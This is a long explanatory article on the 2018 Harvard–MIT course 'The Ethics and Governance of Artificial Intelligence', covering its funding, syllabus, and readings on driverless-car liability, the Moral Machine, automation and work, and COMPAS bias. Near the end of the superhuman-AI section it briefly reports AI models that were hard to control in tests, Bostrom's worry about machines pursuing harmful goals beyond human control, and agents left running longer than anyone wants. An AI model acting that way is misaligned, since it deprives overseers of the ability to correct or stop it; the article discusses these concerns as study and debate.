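# The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence: Zittrain and Ito's 2018 Harvard–MIT Course

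## How the course was set up, taught and recorded

Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Joi Ito of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) taught the course "The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence" together in spring 2018. It covered what happens when software takes over judgments that people used to make, and who should set the rules for that software. Students from both universities met for a weekend and six Tuesday evenings, alongside a group of technologists and other professionals. The course was part of a larger programme of research, teaching and grants, funded mostly by people who had made their fortunes in the technology industry.

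### The teachers and the Fund

Zittrain was a professor of law and of computer science. He had co-founded Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and was its faculty chair. Ito directed the MIT Media Lab until he resigned in September 2019. The lab's research groups worked on subjects ranging from powered ankle prostheses to the ethics of robots. The Harvard Kennedy School's *Science & Democracy Lecture Series* (2018) described him as a professor of the practice at MIT and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School.

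The money came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which a group of donors announced on 10 January 2017. According to the Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), the Fund started with $27 million. LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, pledged $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, which mostly supports journalism and local communities, pledged $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each.

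The donors wanted the humanities and social sciences, not just engineers and companies, to have a say in how AI developed. Zittrain described the common thread as "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people", which could free them for better things or separate large decisions from anyone who understood or answered for them. The Fund focused on systems already in use or close to it. Urs Gasser, the Berkman Klein Center's executive director, told The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that the Center was less focused on the longer-term risks of "Big AI", meaning human-like machines like those in films. The course had a similar focus. Its opening weekend's reading list included a magazine article on superhuman AI, but no evening session was devoted to the subject.

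The first grants followed in July 2017. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million* listed nine recipients, including the Center itself and the Media Lab. The MIT Media Lab announced at the same time that the other seven shared $1.7 million, which leaves about $5.9 million for the two universities. Inside Philanthropy's *Don't Let the Robots Rule* reported that the seven's projects included hubs in Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro, a conference for researchers and ethnographic studies of how people work alongside AI.

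Later awards were split in a similar way. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, reviewed the whole effort for the Miami Foundation, which administered the money. They counted about $23 million in awards between 2017 and 2022, of which about $14.5 million went to the Center and the Media Lab. They put the sum raised at $26 million, not $27 million. Their list of donors does not include Pallotta, whose pledge would exactly account for the difference.

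According to Etulain and colleagues, a steering committee of 18 people, six of them with votes, advised on which grants to make. The director, Tim Hwang, coordinated the choices with the two institutions. The declared style was a "Silicon Valley mindset" of deciding fast, responding to opportunities and keeping procedure light. Apart from one open competition in 2019, the outside grants went to groups that Hwang or the two institutions already knew through their networks.

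The Fund almost certainly paid for part of the course, though the evidence is indirect. The launch announcement included a promise of support for an AI theme in the 2018 round of Assembly, a joint programme of the Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab for technology professionals, and Assembly's *2018 Class* describes the course as part of that round. The Berkman Klein Center also credited the Fund with enabling the two institutions' joint work on AI in general. It is unclear how much of the money went to the course.

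### From internet law to AI

Zittrain and Ito had taught together once before, in 2017, when they gave Assembly's first members a class on internet law called "Internet & Society: The Technologies & Politics of Control". Assembly's *2017 Class* lists nine days of teaching, including one on cryptocurrency, one on government surveillance and the eighth, on AI. The two teachers also debated each other over digital locks on copyrighted works.

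A year later, the topic of that single day had become the whole course, but the framing was still similar. The 2017 description promised to cover "the complex interaction between Internet governance organizations and sovereign states". In the syllabus for the new course, *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Ito and Zittrain (2018) kept the phrase but dropped the word "Internet". They also replaced the earlier class's search for a balance between free circulation of information and the interests of copyright holders with a search for one between regulation and innovation. The two teachers seem to have approached AI as a new case of a dispute they knew well, over who controls a technology once companies have built it and governments have noticed.

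Business Standard described the course as part of a wave of new teaching at universities that had trained Silicon Valley's engineers and now wanted to give computer science something like medicine's code of conduct. The University of Texas at Austin, for example, had just introduced an ethics course for computer scientists. Ito told the *New York Times*, in a remark that MIT News quoted, that "people are scrambling to build a system of ethics" because technologies such as autonomous vehicles could clearly both save people and harm them. On his blog that May, Ito (2018) wrote that he hoped the class would help make the rising generation more thoughtful.

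### The 2018 term

The course began with a dinner for students and Assembly's members on Friday 2 February. Sessions filled most of Saturday and Sunday afternoon. The six Tuesday classes ran from five to seven in the evening on the sixth floor of the Media Lab. The opening weekend lasted ten hours, including lunches, nearly as long as those classes combined.

For that weekend Ito and Zittrain assigned a crash course in the field. It included "Minds, Brains, and Programs", a 1980 paper in which the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding the symbols. They also assigned a practical guide to machine learning (building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand) by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, and "Physiognomy's New Clothes", a critique of software that is supposed to infer people's character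 from their faces. The main reading on machines that might become more intelligent than humans was "The Doomsday Invention", a 2015 *New Yorker* article.

Students read court opinions, law review articles, company statements and a lot of journalism instead of a textbook. All of it was free online through links in the syllabus and H2O, the Harvard Law School Library's platform for course materials. The six classes went as follows.

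| Date (2018) | Theme | Principal readings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Autonomy, system design, agency and liability | M.C. Elish, "Moral Crumple Zones"; David Vladeck, "Machines without Principals"; Azim Shariff and others, "Whose Life Should Your Car Save?" |
| 13 February | Algorithmic bias | Cathy O'Neil, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (opening chapters); *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*; ProPublica, "How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm" |
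| 27 February | Ownership, control and access | John Danaher, "The Threat of Algocracy"; Facebook, "Information Operations and Facebook" |
| 20 March | Governance, explainability and accountability | Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, "Seeing without Knowing"; Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, "Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City" |
| 3 April | Labour, automation and regulation | Jason Furman, "Is This Time Different?"; Meg Leta Ambrose, "Regulating the Loop"; Iyad Rahwan, "Society-in-the-Loop" |
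| 10 April | Ethics, morals and frontiers | The Media Lab's *Moral Machine* website; Joi Ito, "Resisting Reduction" |

Bias had by far the longest reading list, covering criminal sentencing, predictive policing, credit scoring and image recognition. The last class drew heavily on the Media Lab's own work. Students tried the *Moral Machine*, where members of the public choose whom a driverless car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, and read Ito's manifesto against reducing society to something a machine can optimise.

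The only large assignment was a final project, due on 20 April. Working alone or in small groups, students had to propose a solution to a problem or some other way to "move the ball forward in this field". Acceptable formats included a policy recommendation, a project proposal and working code. The teachers said they allowed this range because the issues were new, several disciplines had taken them up at different speeds, and students from those disciplines could work out for themselves what they had to contribute.

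Class discussion adapted to the news. On 20 March, when the theme was explainability, students discussed a self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona days earlier. In Harvard Law School's account of the course, Zittrain pressed questions of rights and regulation while Ito brought in philosophy and politics, with digressions on music copyright and the moral limits that Japanese culture puts on capitalism. When a student asked how online companies treat customer data, Zittrain answered that American law relies too heavily on choice, since nobody can keep track of so many privacy options. If the choice is between being cheated and not being cheated, he said, "don't give me the choice. Just don't screw me over." Ito replied that doctors have a duty of care as well as a requirement to obtain consent, and that the digital world had no equivalent. The exchange doesn't settle what such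 a duty would require of a company like Facebook, but it shows how the two taught together, with Zittrain criticising a legal rule and Ito suggesting an alternative from another profession.

### Assembly's members and their projects

The class drew on Harvard Law School students, MIT students and the members of Assembly. The Assembly members made the course unusual because they already built or managed technology for a living and were studying alongside people training to regulate it. The number of students who enrolled is unclear.

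Assembly was Zittrain's idea. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018*, its 2018 members took the class, then did a week-long design thinking exercise, then spent twelve weeks building things in small teams. The Center counted 19 members, including software developers, machine learning specialists, project managers and public policy experts. It had announced 21 in December 2017, according to its *AI* page on its teaching, so two probably dropped out before or during the programme.

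The members finished six projects, separate from the assignment that the university students handed in. One was the Dataset Nutrition Label, modeled on the labels on food packaging. A machine learning model picks up the gaps and distortions in its training data, and the person who trains it has often had no part in collecting that data. The label was meant to raise the standard of datasets before anyone built a model on them, when faults are easier to fix than after a bank or a court has started to use the result. Other teams wrote a playbook for cities that buy or build AI systems and made a tool to stop facial recognition software from working on photographs posted online. None of the three needs a new law, and each helps a person decide whether to train on a dataset, sign a contract or post a picture.

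### The 2019 course

When Zittrain and Ito taught together for a third time, in spring 2019, they replaced the survey course with "Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI". Ito wrote in his introduction to the new course that the research had matured, and that going deep in a few areas had become more interesting than going over what many people probably already knew. The course covered three problems: fairness; interpretability, or how far people can understand how a model reaches its outputs; and adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a model fail.

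After an introductory session, the class went through all three problems three times. The first pass, diagnosis, looked for the technical root of each problem. The second, prognosis, covered the harm each could do to society, and the third, intervention, weighed the benefits and drawbacks of possible remedies. That makes ten sessions, the number Ito (2019) later gave in *The interdisciplinary imperative of Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Governance*. Zittrain and Ito called the arrangement "somewhat nontraditional". It had one clear advantage over the 2018 plan, which was that students returned to each problem. In 2018, a class could spend two hours on bias in February and never come back to it. The new arrangement also narrowed the subject a great deal, since labour, market power and liability for accidents, which were all in the 2018 calendar, were no longer among the main topics.

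Two-thirds of the way through the course, Ito reported that the class was beginning to see how difficult the problems were and that he felt "a bit overwhelmed". Every attempt to define fairness, just one of those problems, had already failed.

### What survives of the 2018 classes

According to the 2018 syllabus, the teachers might record or stream parts of the class, and students were asked to complete a waiver. On 19 June 2018, ten weeks after the last session, Evers (2018) published *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a video series named after the course, on the Media Lab's website. It is unclear which sessions the series covers, how long the recordings run and who speaks in them, so it can't be assumed to be a complete record of the term.

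Fellows and affiliates of the two institutions often helped to run the sessions, but Assembly's description of the course does not name them. Harvard Law School's account mentions one outside speaker, Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, who joined by video link.

Speakers from other years are easily added to that list by mistake. The Berkman Klein Center's course catalogue puts both the 2018 and 2019 courses under the 2019 title, and the 2019 course was a seminar with visiting speakers at most meetings. O'Neil is the most likely to be listed under the wrong year. She joined the 2019 class, but students read the same opening chapters of her book in both years, and she gave a talk at the Center during the 2017–2018 academic year. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University whose essay on interpretability was optional reading in 2018, also spoke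 to the 2019 class. The security expert Bruce Schneier lectured to the 2017 class and took part in Assembly in 2018, but his part in Assembly is not evidence that he spoke to the 2018 class.

The later course is much better documented, largely thanks to Samantha Bates, a research associate at Harvard Law School who worked on both courses. In 2019 she wrote summaries of the readings to help the teachers prepare. Ito thought it a waste to keep them as crib notes, so he published them on his blog. Apart from a few reported scenes, the best evidence of what the 2018 class argued about is the readings Zittrain and Ito assigned.

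## Autonomy: driverless cars, work and superhuman machines

Driverless vehicles came up in at least four of the course's six evening classes. For 6 February, students read about who should pay when an automated machine hurts someone; for 3 April, about self-driving trucks and the future of work; and for 10 April, about whom a car should spare in a crash. On 20 March, they discussed a fatal crash that was in the news. The course spent much less time on machines more intelligent than people.

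### Blame and liability

When an automated system fails, the public tends to blame whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Students read a 2016 conference version of the paper, and the Fund later helped pay for the research behind the journal article.

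One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control without some of the plane's usual protections. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

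French investigators listed the plane's feedback systems and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish traced part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so in a crash like this one, only the human can officially fail. Automation also weakens the skills and attention pilots need in the rare emergencies it leaves them to handle.

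Elish did not think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The operators had no way to see the fault, and the public learned of the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already finished their work. A moral crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident that the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent.

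Elish wrote about public blame, while Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) deals with legal liability. (In a footnote, he attributes Flight 447 to pilot error, an account that Elish disputes.) Vladeck thought that existing product liability law could handle most driverless car crashes, since lawyers can usually trace them to a faulty part, a bad design or a careless person. Courts can also infer a defect that nobody has found. Toyota paid $1.3 billion to settle car owners' claims over sudden acceleration, although engineers never isolated the cause.

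The hard case is a rare accident with no traceable defect. Vladeck imagined a pedestrian, Mrs Arnold, who darts in front of a car programmed to avoid hitting people whatever the consequences. The car could swerve into a brick wall or brake hard, but it brakes gently and hits her. Every part worked, so she can't point to a manufacturing defect. To prove a design defect, she would have to hire experts to show that a better design was feasible and worth its cost, and jurors might still find the car's response sensible.

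For such cases Vladeck proposed strict liability, under which the car's makers pay without proof of fault. He could not rely on the usual justification, that the product is unusually dangerous, because he expected driverless cars to be safer than ordinary ones. He argued instead that people should not bear losses they did nothing to cause, and that manufacturers can spread the cost through the price of their cars. He also thought money was better spent on victims than on lawyers, and that companies innovate more readily under a predictable rule.

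The sensors and software may come from different companies, so Vladeck suggested making them all jointly liable as a "common enterprise". His alternative was to treat the car as a legal person that carries its own insurance, which would let owners share the cost. The first option seems more practical, because a car has no money of its own and the law could instead require the manufacturer or owner to buy the same insurance.

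Vladeck conceded that every accident might turn out to have a traceable cause. The best-known cases since then have been closer to the kind Elish studied, in which a person and a machine fail together.

### The Tempe crash and later rulings

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. When the class discussed the crash two days later, students agreed that they would not blame the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. One of them, Jessy Lin, told Harvard Law School that the operator should not "take on the brunt of the failures of the system". The course had assigned Elish's paper six weeks earlier, and the students' view was close to hers.

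Later evidence was mixed. According to Elish, Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off whenever Uber's software was driving. But police thought the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that she denied using her phone, and that the National Transportation Safety Board named her failure as the main cause. Newsday reported that the board also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers, and Arizona's oversight of testing.

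Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2020 they charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. KTNV reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. The students were right that Uber bore much of the responsibility, but clearing Vasquez completely is hard to defend if she was watching a show. Elish's idea can apply to an operator who is partly at fault, provided she takes more of the blame than her control over the system warrants.

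In a later civil case, a federal jury found in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% responsible for a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, according to CBT News. George McGee drove a Tesla through a junction there in 2019 with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, but the jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

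In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the $243 million award against Tesla, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July three state attorneys general asked an appeals court to cancel the award or reduce its $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

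Vladeck expected companies to settle complex cases to avoid the cost of fighting them, and Tesla now seems to be doing so. It reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the Benavides trial. It has since settled several other cases, including one over a fatal 2023 collision with a fire engine, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms of that settlement are confidential, so other victims can learn little from it.

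China's Supreme People's Court took a similar view of shared fault in September 2026. 安 (2026) explained in *读懂最高法新规* that, under the court's guidance, a driver who switches on driver assistance is still the driver. If a defect and the driver's mistake combine to cause a crash, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer. Courts can also order companies to hand over driving data, which should ease the problem of proof that worried Vladeck. Such data can also count against the driver. In one fatal crash in Texas, American investigators found that a Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

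### Whom should a car save?

Iyad Rahwan's group at the Media Lab built the *Moral Machine*, the website that students tried for the last class. Each visitor gets 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The site varies the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status. It also varies whether they are people or pets, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The researchers could compare millions of answers to estimate how much each feature affected visitors' choices.

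*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), published six months after the course ended, reported the results from about 40 million decisions collected in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The participants were volunteers, many of them young men, so the results don't represent the world's population.

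A popular preference is also not necessarily a good rule. The National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation* summarised a talk in which Ito pointed out that a German report on driverless cars had rejected discrimination by age, although people who answered an online poll favoured children.

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported that 76% of people in one survey thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect them. Ito summed up their attitude to the car that sacrifices its passenger as "everyone should buy that car, but I wouldn't". His main conclusion from this result was that markets alone would not produce cars that people consider ethical.

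That follows if companies build what buyers want, since each buyer is safer when other people's cars would sacrifice their passengers, but less safe when their own car would. It is much less clear that regulation would solve the problem. People in the 2016 surveys disliked the government requiring such sacrifices, and said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if it did. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, a rule that puts buyers off could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

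A common objection is that these dilemmas almost never happen, because a car that can see enough to choose between victims can usually see enough to brake earlier. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who spoke at the same event as Ito, gave examples from ordinary driving that answer this. A car passing between a school bus and a cyclist has to give one of them more room, even if nobody is about to die. Over millions of journeys, that choice moves risk from some people to others. Lin added that "programmed decisions are premeditated decisions", while a human driver in an emergency mostly reacts. His points are a good reason to care how cars distribute risk, but a weaker defence of the *Moral Machine*, which asked about deaths that were certain rather than shifts in risk.

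Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. As Elish noted, Google had given up on cars that hand control back to a person in difficult moments, so Waymo's passengers can't become its crumple zone and take the blame for a crash. The cars still make strange mistakes. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The cars had misread the road and did not face a choice between victims.

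### Decisions made in advance

Zittrain was more interested in who could give a driverless car orders than in whom it should harm or save. Harvard Magazine (2019) reported that the course used driverless cars to get students beyond the latter question. Could the police arrest someone by having the car lock its doors and drive to the station? Could a city order an evacuation by sending every car out of town with the people inside? Could a passenger declare an emergency and make all the other cars move aside?

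A human driver settles such questions on the spot and can refuse an order. With a driverless car, someone has to settle them when writing the software, perhaps years earlier. Zittrain told Harvard Law School that rules written in 2018 might decide what happens in 2025, and called this a movement of autonomy "from the present to the past". By then, the people who wrote the rules may have left the company, and the passenger may not know the rules exist.

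Zittrain argues in *Openness and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that handing decisions to machines can free people to turn their attention to something more interesting or important. The danger is that they also hand over the power to set the agenda and then stop watching. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Some starting questions around pervasive autonomous systems*, he asks whether society must now assign responsibility for things it used to accept as fate. For example, people might accept a driver's panicked swerve as fate, but if a programmer chose the car's direction in advance, a victim's family can ask why.

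Zittrain later applied the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that take a general goal and pursue it online without further instructions. In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now* (2024), an essay for The Atlantic, he warned that people could set agents running and forget about them, leaving them to act long after anyone wanted them to. He suggested labelling agents' internet traffic, so that others could trace it to whoever was responsible, and giving agents an expiry limit. Packets of data on the internet already have such a limit, which stops lost packets from circulating forever.

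### Work and the social contract

The class of 3 April turned from accidents to jobs. Jason Furman, then Barack Obama's chief economic adviser, argued in *Is This Time Different?* (2016) that the economy needed more AI, because productivity growth had slowed in nearly all rich countries. He did not expect mass unemployment. Earlier machines destroyed many jobs, but they also made goods cheaper and people richer, and the extra spending created work elsewhere.

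Furman cautioned against taking too much reassurance from this, because people may keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay. His staff estimated that automation threatened 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour but only 4% of those paying more than $40. The share of American men of prime working age who had a job or were looking for one had also been falling for decades. He therefore worried that this time would be the same, with more inequality and more people out of the labour force. He recommended better education, training and help with finding work, and opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income, which he thought would mean giving up on employment. His argument depends on displaced workers finding work that machines can't do more cheaply. That assumption was safer for the narrow systems of 2016 than for software that can take on almost any office task.

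Rahwan asked how the public could have a say in such systems. His *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) starts from the engineer's idea of a "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system, corrects its mistakes and is accountable for them. This works when the system has a narrow task and everyone agrees what a mistake is. But a news feed or a fleet of driverless cars affects millions of people with conflicting interests, and no single operator can represent them all.

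Rahwan therefore added a social contract, the idea in political philosophy that people accept rules in exchange for a say in them and a share of the benefits. Society first has to agree on trade-offs, such as safety against privacy, and on who bears the burdens. Engineers then have to turn the agreement into goals that a program can follow, and auditors check that it does. Rahwan admitted that the tools for this were missing. Ethicists and lawyers rarely state values precisely enough to program, and engineers can't always measure a system's side effects.

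The *Moral Machine* was one attempt to supply the values. A government can learn from its forty million answers what visitors to a website prefer, but not whether to overrule those preferences, as the German report did on age. Rahwan's loop still needs an institution with the authority to make that decision and enforce it.

### Superhuman AI and "Resisting Reduction"

Of the opening weekend's nine required readings, only "The Doomsday Invention", Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was mainly about superhuman AI. Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal so effectively that humanity could not stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in the profile that he did not expect such AI before 2070. Vladeck's article also quotes Bostrom on whether machines that make their own plans are more like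 persons. Otherwise the syllabus leaned towards the sceptics, and its optional readings included Robert Burton's essay "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love A.I."

Searle's paper, also required, is more substantial. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His replies convince people outside that he knows the language, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole room understands, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still know no Chinese. Whoever is right, Bostrom's argument is unaffected, because a machine that competently pursues a harmful goal is dangerous whether or not it understands anything.

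Ito's own answer was his 2017 manifesto, "Resisting Reduction". He compared belief in the Singularity, a point at which runaway machine intelligence transforms the world, to a religion whose followers, in his view, reduce life to a problem that enough computing power can solve. He argued that societies and ecosystems have no single goal to maximise, and that when one part of them grows without limit, the whole suffers. Ito thought that corporations already worked like superintelligent machines, made of people and set to maximise profit. He wanted designers to see themselves as part of the systems they change, and in a talk at the National Academies he illustrated this with a joke about a man who complains of being stuck in traffic and is told that he is the traffic. He also wanted designers to aim for "extended intelligence", in which machines add to what groups of people can do together.

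By the end of 2026, machines were doing some of the hardest intellectual work without people. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that November of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. This counts against the essay's view of machine intelligence as mainly an extension of human groups. It doesn't refute Ito's central claim, because a fair society, unlike a proof, has no definite standard of success.

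His comparison with corporations now looks stronger, but it is no longer an alternative to Bostrom's worry. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models that were hard to control in tests. Companies competing for profit are building the machines that Bostrom warned about, so a course today would have to teach the two arguments together.

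## Bias, explanation and accountability in automated decisions

When the course began, courts, police forces and banks were already using software to help make decisions about people. On 13 February and 20 March, students discussed whether those decisions were fair and what explanation people could demand for them. Their main case was the risk assessment tool, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. American judges use these scores when setting bail and, in some states, when sentencing.

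### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, a company in Michigan, made a tool called COMPAS that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how four journalists tested it in 2016 on people in Broward County, Florida. They obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, and matched them with court records by name and birth date. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They counted scores of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as higher risk.

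The journalists had two years of records for 7,214 people. COMPAS was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, but the types of errors it made differed between the two groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher-risk score but did not reoffend (share of non-reoffenders) | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low-risk score but reoffended (share of reoffenders) | 28% | 48% |
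| Reoffended after a higher-risk score (share of those with such scores) | 63% | 59% |

Students also read a reply in the *Washington Post*, *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016), in which Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases. They found that white and black defendants with the same score reoffended at nearly the same rate. Among defendants who scored seven, for example, 60% of white people and 61% of black people reoffended. If those figures had differed, a judge would have had to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

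Both sides were right about the numbers. For example, imagine two groups of 100 defendants, with 50 reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A, it flags 30 reoffenders, who make up 60% of the 50 people it flags. The other 20 are wrongly flagged, which is 40% of the group's 50 non-reoffenders. In group B, it flags 12 reoffenders and 20 people altogether, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 non-reoffenders, or 10%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get one.

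Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general formula:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses. If *p* differs between two groups but PPV is the same, an imperfect tool can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR in the two groups. Suppose a better tool wrongly flagged only 10% of non-reoffenders in group A and still caught 30 reoffenders. Then 30 of the 35 people it flagged there would reoffend, so group A's PPV would be 86%, no longer equal to group B's 60%.

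The formula can't settle which kind of equality matters more. That depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. If they go to jail, someone with a wrongly high score loses their freedom. If they get drug treatment, the people the tool misses lose out. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore suggested changing the consequence, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. This is a better response than looking for a cleverer score, because a legislature can change the consequences of a score but not the arithmetic.

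### Predictive policing

ProPublica counted arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues noted that if police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, they may arrest black people more often than white people for the same behaviour. A score can then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate the difference in how much crime they commit.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how such a distortion could grow in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), which the syllabus paired with a talk by Lum. They ran police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold forecasts of where crime would happen. They also combined a national health survey with city population data to estimate where people actually used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread across much of the city, but the recorded crimes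 clustered in a few mostly poor, non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent police back to those areas, targeting black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Those crimes were added to the next day's data, so the algorithm predicted a higher likelihood of crime in the same places, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

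Drug crime is close to the worst case for this feedback loop, because buyers and sellers rarely report each other and police find most offences by looking for them. Victims report many burglaries regardless of where police patrol, which should weaken the loop. The simulation shows that the loop can occur but doesn't measure how strong it is in a real city.

### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis, who was driving a car that someone had used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and no contest to driving the car without its owner's consent. According to The New York Times' *When an Algorithm Helps Send You to Prison* (2017), the judge cited a high COMPAS score, among other factors, and gave him six years in prison and five years of supervision.

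Loomis argued that the court's use of the score had denied him due process in three ways. Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check that the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The score described groups of similar offenders, although he had a right to an individualized sentence. It also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community, and judges have to give other reasons for the sentence. The court required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings that:

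- the formula is secret;
- the scores rest on group data;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders;
- tools of this kind need constant monitoring and updating.

Loomis's objection to the use of sex was the weakest of the three. ProPublica found that among Broward County defendants with high scores, 61% of men but only 48% of women reoffended. A tool that treats the sexes alike can therefore overstate women's risk. His point about group data is true of every such score, but it also applies to judges, whose hunches about a defendant come from experience with earlier defendants.

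The secrecy argument was much stronger, and the court's warnings don't answer it. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about this defendant. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

### Transparency and explanation

The students thought courts should not use secret formulas at all. One of them, Arjun Adusumilli, told Harvard Law School that people want reasons when someone's liberty is at stake, "even if the thing is statistically great". Two of the readings for 20 March dealt with how to provide such reasons.

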